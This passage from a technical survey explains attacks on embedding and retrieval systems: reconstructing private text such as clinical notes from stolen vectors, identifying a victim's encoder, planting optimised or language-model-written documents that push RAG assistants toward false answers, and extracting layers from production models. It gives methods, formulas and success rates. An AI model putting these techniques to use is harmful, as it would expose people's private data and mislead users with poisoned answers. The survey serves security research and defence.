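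On QNLI with vectors from SBERT, an open encoder, about three fifths of the gain over the direct attack came from things anyone can download. The direct attack scored 12.6. Adding the free encoder and the extra public text, without training the surrogate to resemble the victim, raised the score to 17.0, and adding the imitation loss raised it to 19.8. The choice of free encoder made little difference, since swapping one for another changed the similarity between reconstructions and originals by less than two points.

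The attack did far better on clinical notes than those Rouge-L scores suggest. With 4,000 leaked notes and SBERT vectors, it recovered the patient's age 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the direct attack. It recovered diseases 79.1% of the time, compared with 19.4%, and items of medical history 65.4% of the time, compared with 17.5%. In one example, its only error was to write "a past of cardiomyopathy" instead of "a history of cardiomyopathy". Huang and colleagues used only the first sentence of each note, and those sentences follow a pattern (age, sex, history, complaint), which probably made them much easier to recover than film reviews.

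### A matrix between two embedding spaces

Huang's adapter is a matrix, and a matrix alone will carry an attack a long way. The modem guide and the woodworking review show why. Rotating all the vectors clockwise by a quarter turn sent the query (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) and the guide (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.8). A thief who knows both versions of these two vectors can solve for the matrix that undoes the rotation:

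$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the review's rotated vector, (0, −1), by W gives the original, (1, 0). Two known pairs were enough to translate the vector of a third text that the thief had never seen.

Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, so no matrix translates perfectly, and Chen and colleagues look for the one with the smallest error. If the rows of E_V are the victim's vectors for the leaked texts, and the rows of E_A are the attacker's own vectors for the same texts, the matrix that minimises the total squared error is

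$$W = (E_V^{\top}E_V)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A$$

Calculating W takes one step and no training. If there are fewer pairs than entries in each vector, the inverse in the formula does not exist. The attacker can then use a standard substitute, the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest of the many matrices that fit equally well. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and passes the result to a language model that turns vectors from the attacker's own encoder into text. Chen and colleagues trained that model on 150,000 public sentences in about three hours on one GPU, and the same model works for any victim.

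With 1,000 leaked pairs, this method, ALGEN, scored a Rouge-L of 41.3 on text-embedding-3-large and 41.5 on text-embedding-ada-002. The language model scored 54.2 on vectors from its own encoder, which needed no translation, so using the matrix lowered the score by only about a quarter. With a single leaked pair, ALGEN scored about 10, against 7.1 for random vectors on the same collection. Chen and colleagues describe the single-pair attack as partly successful, but the gain over random vectors is small. Thirty pairs brought the score above 20.

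Shuffling the entries of every vector in the same secret order does little to stop the attack, because a shuffle is a matrix multiplication that W can incorporate. On a collection of short sentences, shuffling lowered Rouge-L for text-embedding-ada-002 only from 38.2 to 33.9. The score falls more when the text covers an unfamiliar subject. On web passages embedded with the same encoder, the attack scored 19.1 when trained to generate text on a different collection and 24.2 when trained on similar passages.

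### Attacks that need queries but no leak

Two later methods need neither leaked pairs nor a network trained for each encoder, but they must query the victim's encoder. In ZSInvert (2025), as Raelijohn and colleagues summarise it, a language model drafts a text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, keeping the changes that bring its embedding closer to the stolen vector.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, build the text one token at a time. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens, and a free encoder on the attacker's machine embeds each resulting sentence. A matrix translates these vectors into the victim's space. The attacker sends only the most promising sentences to the victim's encoder and uses the true vectors that come back to recalculate the matrix. Here E holds the local vectors gathered so far and Ẽ holds the victim's vectors for the same sentences:

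$$W = (E^{\top}E + \lambda I)^{-1}E^{\top}\tilde{E}$$

The term λI, as in ridge regression, keeps the inverse well defined even with few sentences. The attack then ranks each candidate by its probability under the language model and by how close its translated vector is to the stolen one. It keeps the ten best partial sentences and moves on to the next token. The subject of the text doesn't matter, because the matrix needs to be accurate only near one stolen vector.

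On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored a Rouge-L of 26.1, against 14.8 for ALGEN. On biomedical texts it scored 24.6 against 13.9. It produced a different sentence from the vector of a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building equipment, but that sentence still named BACnet and described what the protocol does. Someone reading a company's stolen files would find that useful even though few of the words match.

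Kim and colleagues gave the rival methods only 1,000 training pairs, all from a different collection. Vec2Text, which normally trains on millions, scored about 9. That is a fair test if the thief has only a small leak on the wrong subject, but Zero2Text assumes a thief who can query the encoder and could therefore buy millions of pairs on any subject for tens of dollars. Zero2Text's real advantages are that it needs no training and no guess about what the documents contain. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) instead reconstructs text from the vector without sending guesses back through the encoder.

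### Translation without any pairs

A thief may have only the vectors, without the matching text or access to the encoder. Jha and colleagues built vec2vec for this case. It relies on encoders' tendency to arrange texts in similar patterns even when their coordinates have nothing in common, much as the rotated vectors kept all their cosines. If the patterns are similar enough, a network can learn to map one encoder's vectors onto another's without any matched pairs to train on.

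Vec2vec trains a translator F₁ from the unknown space into the space of an encoder that the attacker controls, and a translator F₂ back again. Other networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, which forces the translations to look like real members of the target space. That alone would allow a translator to produce plausible vectors for the wrong texts. Training therefore also penalises any vector x that does not survive the round trip, through the average over all vectors of

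$$\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2$$

and any change in the dot products between pairs of vectors. In one test, dropping either of these penalties cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two open encoders on a million vectors from each, computed from different Wikipedia passages. To test a translation, they looked for its nearest neighbour among 8,192 candidates in the target space. For encoders with different backbones, the nearest neighbour was the right text 82% to 100% of the time. With only 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, accuracy for one pair dropped from 92% to 81%, and with 10,000 it dropped to 1%. A small company's database might therefore be too small to translate.

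The results were much weaker on hospital records, where the nearest neighbour was right only 1% to 60% of the time for encoders with different backbones. A real attack could be harder still, because the translators had learned from a million Wikipedia vectors made by the "unknown" encoder, and a thief with only a hospital's database would not have those vectors.

Jha and colleagues also ran a ready-made inversion method on translated vectors and asked GPT-4o whether the output revealed anything about the original text. For the best pairs of encoders, the answer was yes for 80% of 50 sampled Enron emails. One email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) does the same kind of alignment with linear maps instead of deeper networks.

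### Whether an open encoder and a map can replace a copy

A thief uses an encoder to produce training pairs and to check guesses. If the victim relies on a paid service that is still on sale, the thief can pay to use it for both. Zero2Text sent about 2,180 short sentences per recovered text, or 13,880 tokens, which costs about 0.18 cents at the price of text-embedding-3-large. At that rate, the $286 that Tamber and colleagues spent on their most expensive copy would cover about 160,000 texts. A copy would save money only if the thief wanted to recover more texts than that, though it would also keep the guesses out of the provider's logs.

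A thief who can't query the encoder can't copy it through queries and has only the leaked data. Published attacks combine that data with a free encoder. Huang describes the surrogate as stealing the victim's encoder, but it is a free encoder with a matrix attached. An open encoder and a map can already recover a text's subject and some of its names and phrases, so a thief doesn't need a copy of the victim's encoder for that.

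Recovering the exact wording takes final corrections that depend on very small differences between vectors. Vec2Text's initial guesses had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.95 with the stolen vector but were almost never exactly right, while its best results had a cosine of about 0.99. Kim and colleagues tested the maps by translating the true text's vector into OpenAI's space and comparing it with OpenAI's own vector for that text. On biomedical text, ALGEN's matrix reached a cosine of 0.28 for text-embedding-3-large and Zero2Text's reached 0.54. With errors that large, a thief can't tell a nearly correct sentence from a correct one.

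A faithful copy of the embedding model might close that gap, but nobody appears to have tried inversion using a copy like those Tamber and colleagues trained. A copy would be most useful against a service that has since shut down, if someone had made it before the service closed. For Voyage 4 indexes, the free voyage-4-nano already offers something similar.

Encoders that companies use only inside their own products, such as Cursor's, are the best protected. A thief who took Cursor's stored vectors could not buy more from the same encoder, and would have to rely on leaked pairs of texts and vectors, or on translating the vectors into another encoder's space without such pairs. Code is also harder to recover than prose. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* reports similarity scores between reconstructed and original text of 47 to 68 out of 100 for short code snippets, and 87 to 98 for prose.

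### Identifying an open encoder

When the victim uses an open encoder, the thief can download the same network instead of extracting a copy. They can then generate as many text-vector pairs as they want and check guesses without paying a provider or being seen by one. Training Vec2Text took 32 hours on five GPUs for GTR-base, which ran locally, and about 62 hours for text-embedding-3-small, which had to be queried over the internet. A company that replaces a paid encoder with an open one therefore makes inversion somewhat cheaper and much easier to hide.

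The thief still has to find out which encoder produced the vectors. The length of the vectors narrows the list, and a single leaked document with its vector is enough to identify the encoder, because the thief can embed the document with each candidate and see which one reproduces the vector. Without such a pair, the thief can use the Embedding Inference Attack of Raelijohn and colleagues, which rules out any candidate that would have returned different documents from the victim's system. Their main concern is a search system with public documents but private user queries, such as one where school pupils ask for homework help and mention a relative's illness.

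The attacker sees which documents come back, but no similarity scores. For each query, the victim's set of results, Sᵛ, and the candidate's, Sᶜ, give a Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|S^v \cap S^c|}{|S^v \cup S^c|}$$

If the victim returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 7, the Jaccard similarity J is 2/4 = 0.5, and the attacker rules that candidate out. The right encoder should score 1 on every query, so the attacker keeps querying until one candidate is left.

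Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on about 7,400 web passages. They counted how many queries could each distinguish the victim's encoder from all the others. A language model wrote some of the queries as questions about the documents. The attackers also wrote three sets of 11 odd queries by hand: random strings, instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself. The table gives the counts when the system returned three documents.

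| Victim's system | Generated questions (of 7,433) | Random strings (of 11) | Instructions (of 11) | Questions about the system (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 1,249 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| With a reranker | 1,860 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Minimum similarity 0.25 | 1,247 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Minimum similarity 0.50 | 580 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum similarity 0.60 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum similarity 0.75 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

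Odd queries work well because no document answers them, so each encoder ranks the documents more or less arbitrarily, and differently from other encoders. In a test with AnythingLLM, a free program for asking questions about one's own documents, the language model usually refused to answer random strings. The attacker needed only the retrieved documents, which the program still returned.

A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved document and re-sorts the documents. Adding one did not stop the attack, and more generated questions separated the encoders with a reranker than without. But this result is weaker than it looks, because Raelijohn and colleagues counted how often the wrong encoders were ruled out when the victim used a reranker and the attacker did not. The reranker would also change the right encoder's results, so the attacker might rule that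 one out too unless they could guess the reranker and run it themselves.

A minimum similarity, below which the system returns nothing, worked better. At 0.5 it stopped every handwritten query. How much it hurt retrieval depended on the encoder. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, found 54% of relevant passages in its first thousand results without a threshold and 15% with a threshold of 0.5. E5-large-v2 lost nothing even at 0.75 because it gives almost every passage a high score, so the threshold probably protects it less.

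The experiment included no closed encoders. To try them, an attacker would have to pay to embed the whole public collection with each one, which costs little for a few thousand passages. The attack fails if the system hides the retrieved documents, but then users can't check where an answer came from.

### Long texts and noisy vectors

All these attacks do best on short texts. Vec2Text recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages exactly from text-embedding-ada-002, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. It recovered about two thirds of BEIR's Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, word for word. On 128-token news articles it recovered roughly half of the words, not necessarily in order. AnythingLLM splits documents into pieces of 1,000 tokens by default, many times longer than the texts in these experiments. Search queries, chat messages and the opening lines of medical notes are much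 more exposed than whole contracts or reports.

The thief also needs nearly exact copies of the vectors. Morris and colleagues added random noise to GTR-base vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the 768 entries. The noise vector was about 0.28 long, compared with 1 for the embedding. Retrieval quality fell by about 2%, while BLEU, which measures how well word sequences in the recovered text match the original, fell to 13% of its earlier value.

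Attackers can still recover some of the text after a little noise is added to the vectors. In Chen and colleagues' test on text-embedding-ada-002, noise of 0.01 lowered ALGEN's Rouge-L only from 38.2 to 35.6. Noise of 0.05 cut it to 20.6, but accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another also fell, from 74.5% to 49.5%, where guessing would give about 33%. So a little noise hides the exact wording with little damage to the vectors, but hiding the subject takes enough noise to make them much less useful.

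Chen and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was effective, but some of their results don't support this. One defence added noise calibrated to give differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. At the weakest setting they tried, Rouge-L for text-embedding-ada-002 was 11.1 or 12.5, depending on the type of noise, close to the 12.4 they got from random vectors. Accuracy at sorting sentence pairs into three categories stayed close to its level without noise. That task is much less demanding than ranking thousands of documents, however, so the same noise could still make a search index unusable.

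## Planting documents that search systems rank highly

An attacker can also change what a search system returns by adding documents to its collection, without changing the encoder. Many systems search material that outsiders can contribute to, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or a shop's product listings. In corpus poisoning, the attacker writes a document whose vector is close to the vectors of chosen queries and gets it into the collection.

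Companies already pay to push their pages up web search rankings, and planting documents can serve the same commercial motive. Tamber and colleagues named manipulating rankings as a reason to steal an encoder, but they did not try the manipulation. The harm can be greater in an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system passes its top results to a language model that writes the answer. The user may read a false answer without seeing the planted document.

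### How one document can sit near many queries

To reach a single known query, the attacker needs a text whose vector points in almost the same direction as the query's. To reach many queries with one document, they need a compromise. If the query vectors q₁, …, qₙ and the planted document's vector p all have length one, the document's average similarity to the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q_i,p) = \bar{q}\cdot p \le \|\bar{q}\|$$

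where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The best p points in the same direction as q̄, and the length of q̄ limits how well it can do. For two similar queries at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99, so one document could score 0.99 with both. For two unrelated queries at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the limit is 0.71, and genuine documents will probably score higher. One document can therefore cover many questions about one subject, but covering every subject takes many documents.

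The attacker must then find words that produce the chosen vector. This is embedding inversion with a vector the attacker chose rather than stole. Someone with the encoder's weights can calculate its gradients to estimate how much each word change would raise the similarity to the chosen vector. Someone who can only query the encoder has to try changes and compare the vectors that come back. Someone with a different encoder can calculate gradients only for that encoder, not for the one under attack.

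### Attackers who have the victim's encoder

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised 50-token passages against five free encoders, then measured how often a planted passage ranked in the top 20 for queries not used to build it. With the Contriever encoder, one passage planted among 2.7 million ranked in the top 20 for 84.2% of new Google queries, and planting ten raised this to 98.1%. Ten passages succeeded on only 3.8% of queries against DPR, which was trained on matched questions and answers. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half the queries for every encoder.

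Contriever is unusually easy to attack because it compares vectors by their dot product without scaling them to length one. An attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer as well as by turning it towards the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) point out in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that much of the earlier research relied on Contriever, which makes those results a poor guide to other encoders.

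Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine free encoders that searched the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Each planted passage opened with a message the attacker wanted people to read, such as a hostile remark about Harry Potter, followed by an optimised string of words. When they targeted one known query, the passage ranked first on all nine encoders, while the message alone never reached the top ten. To target a subject, they built ten passages using half of the collection's queries about it. On six of the nine encoders, at least one of these passages reached the top ten for more than half of the remaining queries, on average. When they targeted queries on every subject, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders.

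Newer encoders resist the broad kind of attack better. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) planted 50 optimised passages against each of eight free encoders. The table shows, for five of those encoders, the percentage of new queries that returned at least one planted passage in the top 20.

| Encoder | Google queries (NQ) | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
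|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros for GTE don't prove that it can't be poisoned. Li and colleagues used an improved version of the 2023 method and aimed at all kinds of queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a stronger method on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and reached the top ten for every single query they targeted. When they aimed at one subject, that encoder was about as vulnerable as the older ones. Larger encoders may be harder to poison. In the broad attack on HotpotQA, the 0.6-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Embedding returned planted passages for 25.1% of queries, compared with 11.0% for the 8-billion-weight version.

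In one of two tests that resemble real uses, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and had a language model write 150 questions that phone buyers might ask. They used half the questions to optimise ten advertisements and the other half to test them. Ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top ten, but the optimised ones did for 76.2% of the test questions. The iPhone, mentioned in roughly 115,000 passages, reached the top ten about as often. The plain advertisement was a joke about a phone that deletes its owner's photos, so a sensible one might have done better without any optimisation.

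In the other experiment, they loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a free chat program that uses an open encoder by default, and added ten passages optimised against that encoder. The program retrieved at least one of the passages for 65% of 20 questions about Harry, and 35% of its answers turned negative. When they added the hostile message without the optimised words, the program retrieved it for 5% of the questions and no answers turned negative. They had built the passages using Bing searches, before choosing the books or writing the questions. An attacker can therefore prepare text once for a popular open encoder and reuse it against other collections. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker who doesn't know which open encoder a system uses can identify it from the documents the system returns.

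### Attackers who can only send queries

Without gradients, the attacker needs more trial and error, and early results were weaker. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a method that uses only returned vectors with a gradient method on the open encoder GTR-base. With 50 planted passages in a nutrition collection, the vector-only method got a planted passage into the top 20 for 44.3% of queries, against 71.2% for the gradient method. In a financial collection, the figures were 14.3% and 25.2%. The vector-only method did better on scientific papers, at 20.3% against 14.3%, and used much less computing time on all four collections.

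A later test found that planted text worked nearly as well against a paid encoder as against an open one. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, planted ten passages about Harry Potter among MS MARCO's passages and tested them on 62 new queries. They had gradients for the open encoder E5 but only paid access to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Success rates on the two encoders were between 72% and 76%. The test covered only one subject and one small commercial model, but it weakens the case for making a copy first. Anyone who can collect enough vectors to train a copy can also test planted text directly on the service. As with inversion, a copy would mainly save fees on a large number of attempts and keep those attempts out of the provider's logs.

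### Text built on a copy or an unrelated encoder

Strings optimised against one encoder almost never work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between closely related encoders and no successes between different families. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the 2023 experiments in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and also found poor transfer. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested passages built for each of eight encoders on the other seven. Success stayed below 1% for every pair on all three collections, even when the target was Contriever.

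*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a different kind of optimised text as transferable. Later tests of a similarly designed method don't support much optimism about transfer. In *VerTox*, a 2026 paper discussed below, that method's text ranked first for only 1% to 4% of queries on encoders and rerankers it was not built for.

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses an extracted copy of a modern encoder to craft text, then plants that text in a search system running the original. There is therefore no direct comparison of attackers who have the victim's encoder, a copy of it or an unrelated one. Li and colleagues left copies out because a weak copy would make the original look safer than it is, and training good copies of several large encoders was too expensive. They note that attacks on older ranking models usually started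 with a trained imitation, and they call the same approach to newer encoders an important open threat.

A faithful copy should work better for poisoning than an unrelated encoder, since it shares the original's embedding space. But poisoning depends on how the original encodes passages, and on unfamiliar material the 2024 copy of Cohere's encoder was a much worse substitute for the original when encoding passages than when encoding queries.

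Optimised passages are also often strings of unrelated words in several languages, whereas Tamber and colleagues trained the copy on ordinary web passages and searches. Jagielski and colleagues' copied image classifiers agreed with the original much less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. A copied text encoder might show a similar drop, so passages optimised against it could succeed at any rate between the near-zero rates for unrelated encoders and the high rates for the victim's own.

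Voyage AI's free voyage-4-nano shares an embedding space with the company's paid encoders, so it would be a good model for testing whether planted passages transfer to them. If passages optimised against it also ranked highly with the largest paid encoder, an attacker would not need to copy that encoder.

### Persuasive text that needs no encoder

An attacker could also ignore encoders and write a document that seems to answer the question. The usual crude method is to paste the query into the text. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, this got a planted passage into the top ten for 31% to 96% of single known queries, depending on the encoder, and into first place for 6% to 84%. It mostly failed when the target was a whole subject, because the attacker didn't know how people would word their questions.

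A language model can write something much more convincing. In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a query and its top-ranked genuine document, and asked for a misleading rival. They also trained three smaller language models to write such rivals, rewarding text that scored well on SimLM, a free encoder. They planted one document per query in eight collections and tested these documents on five systems not used in the training. The table shows how often the planted document ranked first, averaged over the collections.

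| Target | Type | Optimised word strings | Prompted language model | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Free encoder | 0% | 54% | 74–82% |
| Cohere | Paid encoder | 1% | 66% | 84–89% |
| RepLLaMA | Free encoder | 1% | 55% | 80–84% |
| SPLADE | Learned keyword search | 1% | 62% | 78–85% |
| RankLLaMA | Reranker | 0% | 49% | 58–68% |

The Cohere encoder in their worked example is embed-english-v3.0, one of the two that Tamber and colleagues copied. An attacker who has never queried it can prompt a language model to write documents that rank first for about two thirds of known queries. Training on an unrelated free encoder raises that share to up to 89%. A perfect copy could add at most 11 percentage points to the 89%. Fluent text transfers well because encoders of very different designs all learn to favour passages that look like good answers.

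Fluent text is also harder to detect. Filters can look for high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The optimised strings in these tests had average perplexities of about 6,000 to 10,000, compared with 12 to 32 for the trained models' documents. But Ben-Tov and Sharif got optimised text past such a filter by also optimising for fluency, and kept most of their success on the one encoder they tried.

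The planted documents also misled language models. Huang and colleagues asked two models 100 questions, each with up to ten retrieved passages. Accuracy reached 70% with genuine passages but stayed near 30% when planted documents were mixed in, however many passages the models received.

These results remove much of the reason to steal an encoder, but only for attackers who know the queries. Each document in the *VerTox* tests targeted one query, and its author had already seen the top genuine result. By contrast, Ben-Tov and Sharif's ten passages reached most of the unseen queries about a subject. Reaching that many queries with so few documents probably still takes access to the encoder, though none of these studies tested how many unseen queries a well-written, unoptimised article would reach. An attacker who can publish thousands of pages may not mind needing more documents, since the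 trained models wrote each one in about a second.

### Rerankers and keyword search

Most tests of poisoning simplify the search system. Real systems often split documents into chunks before encoding them and use a reranker to re-sort the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how these steps affect PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that puts the target question into the planted text. Across three sets of questions and six language models, a simple system gave the attacker's answer to 84% to 93% of questions. With chunking and a reranker, that fell to between 12% and 17%.

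The success rates for the simple system overstate the harm. With GPT-4o and the Google questions, 88.2% of answers matched the attacker's, but 32.6% contained the correct answer, so at least a fifth contained both. Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Chunking probably contributed a lot, since with chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document was only about a third as similar to the query as the whole document was.

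The protection did not last once the attacker planned for it. Nie and colleagues used open rerankers of the same general type as the victim's to design another attack that could survive both steps, and it succeeded for 89% to 96% of questions in the full system. In *VerTox*, the reranker was the hardest of the five targets, but the trained models' documents still ranked first for 58% to 68% of queries. Rerankers favour passages that answer the question directly, and a language model can easily imitate such passages.

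Many companies use hybrid search, which merges vector results with those of a keyword method such as BM25. None of these studies tested poisoning against a hybrid system, but Zhong and colleagues tried their passages on BM25 alone. The 50 passages that had reached Contriever's top results for nearly every query did not reach BM25's for any. Passages they optimised for BM25 itself, such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, also failed.

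Hybrid search should therefore weaken optimised strings considerably. One common way to merge the vector and keyword lists gives a document 1/(60 + r) points for ranking r-th in a list and adds its points from both. A planted passage that ranks first in the vector list but is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61, or about 0.0164. A genuine document ranked 61st in both lists scores slightly more, 2/121, or about 0.0165. If ten genuine documents rank 61st or higher in both lists, the planted passage misses the top ten. An optimised string that happens to contain words from the query would do better.

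Hybrid search probably helps much less against fluent text, which naturally uses the words of the question it appears to answer. SPLADE also matches on words, although it learns their weights and adds related terms, and it ranked documents written by the trained models above the genuine results for 78% to 85% of queries. Keyword search is therefore most useful against optimised strings, which a stolen encoder would help someone write.

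## Vision encoders inside frontier multimodal models

Frontier multimodal models, the most capable models on sale that accept more than text, include GPT, Claude and Gemini. Because they accept images, attackers can try to mislead them with altered pictures as well as planted text. In many multimodal models, a vision encoder turns pixels into vectors that the language model can process. Someone with a copy of that encoder could calculate how changing each pixel alters those vectors, and use this to design pictures that mislead the model.

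### From pixels to the language model

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses a setup chosen as typical of recent advanced models. The encoder is SigLIP 2, which has about 400 million weights and which anyone can download. It divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers and updates it over 27 layers using the other patches, much as a text encoder does with tokens.

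A search encoder would then reduce these vectors to one. A multimodal model keeps many of them, since a question may concern only one corner of the picture. An adapter merges each block of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 vectors. A projector then converts each of these to the length of the language model's own token vectors. Writing E for the encoder and adapter, P for the projector and x for the picture:

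$$(v_1,\dots,v_M) = E(x), \qquad h_j = P(v_j)$$

The language model reads h₁, …, h_M, the visual tokens, together with the words of the user's question.

Developers often start from a public encoder already trained to match images with captions, such as SigLIP 2 or OpenAI's CLIP. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) describes two common ways to train the projector and language model. Some developers train the projector first and then both together, while others train both together from the start.

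Developers also have to decide whether to keep training the encoder. Schechter Vera and colleagues report that developers often leave it frozen, and that experiments comparing the two choices have given mixed results. In the researchers' own test, further training of Gemma 4's vision encoder greatly improved the resulting embeddings on tasks with images. The choice also affects security, because if a public encoder is left frozen, an attacker can download the same network the model uses.

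### Models without a separate encoder

Some newer models have no vision encoder to steal. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces the approach to Fuyu (2023) and EVE (2024), which fed image patches straight into a language model. Google's Gemma 4 12B does the same with patches of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers each. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), one matrix multiplication with 35 million weights replaces a vision encoder with 550 million. The model then adds information about each patch's position.

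The model processes sound even more simply, by cutting a recording into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 numbers and converting each piece to a vector the same length as its token vectors. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that separate encoders add delay and use more memory. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models to handle text, sound and pictures without encoders. The other Gemma 4 models still have encoders.

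Dropping the encoder hurts a model early in training. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports that a pretrained encoder supplies information about a picture's layout, and that this comes from its trained weights. Over a training run of 8 billion tokens, an encoder with the same architecture but untrained weights extracted no more from pictures than a single matrix did. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which encoder-free models started behind but improved faster as computing power grew. Labs with the largest budgets may therefore have the least need for a separate encoder. Without one, the language model's own layers interpret the picture, so a thief would have to take much of the language model to get the part that handles vision.

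### What the labs disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed whether their current GPT, Claude and Gemini models have separate vision encoders, or whether any such encoder started from a public one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 report as giving no details of the architecture, including the model's size. Google's report on PaLM 2, an earlier language model, withheld similar details. Both companies cited competition, and OpenAI also cited safety.

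Google has said slightly more about Gemini. Shanbhogue and colleagues write that it accepts raw images, video and audio, and that each needs different steps to turn it into tokens. A separate encoder could be one of those steps. Google has released Gemma 4 models both with and without a separate encoder, so they don't show which design Gemini uses.

### Why chat answers don't yield an encoder

The copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders learned from vectors the services returned. A chat service returns text, which carries far less information. In the 512-by-512 example, the encoder and adapter produce 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers, or about 4.7 million bits at 16 bits per number. A 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens holds at most about 1,700 bits. The answer also depends on the user's question and on what the language model learned, so an outsider can't tell which part came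 from the vision encoder.

Even unlimited answers would leave the encoder's vectors undetermined. Suppose the projector begins by multiplying each vector v by a matrix A. If the developer multiplied all the encoder's vectors by an invertible matrix M and replaced A with AM⁻¹, then

$$(AM^{-1})(Mv) = Av$$

and the language model would receive exactly the same input. Both versions would give the same answers to every question about every picture. This matters little to someone designing misleading pictures, since both versions respond to pixel changes in the same way where the language model is concerned. But it means that nobody can recover the original embedding space from chat answers alone.

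An outsider could still train a multimodal model on the service's text answers, which is ordinary distillation. The new model would imitate the service's behaviour as a whole. Its vision encoder would probably start as a public one, and the training wouldn't force it to make the same mistakes as the service's encoder.

### Recovering one layer of a production model

The closest result on production models concerns the output end of the network. A language model's last step multiplies its internal vector, of length h, by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is then converted into a probability. Carlini and colleagues showed that customers could recover W from several commercial models.

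The method works because h is much smaller than the vocabulary. Suppose a model has only three tokens, and its internal vector has two entries, a and b:

$$W\begin{pmatrix} a\\ b\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a\\ b\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a\\ b\\ 2a+b\end{pmatrix}$$

For every prompt, the third score is twice the first plus the second. An outsider who collects a few sets of scores will notice that they all lie in a plane, and so learn that the internal vector has length two. With a real model, the outsider sends more random prompts than the internal vector has entries and counts the independent directions in the resulting scores. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose internal vectors have 2,048 entries, the count was 2,047.

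The directions also determine W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that no outsider can remove this ambiguity for the usual kind of transformer. The ambiguity resembles the matrix M above and the rotated encoder in the toy search.

OpenAI's service showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers reconstructed the full list of scores by raising a few tokens at a time. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models and confirmed the lengths they found.

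| OpenAI model | Length of internal vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

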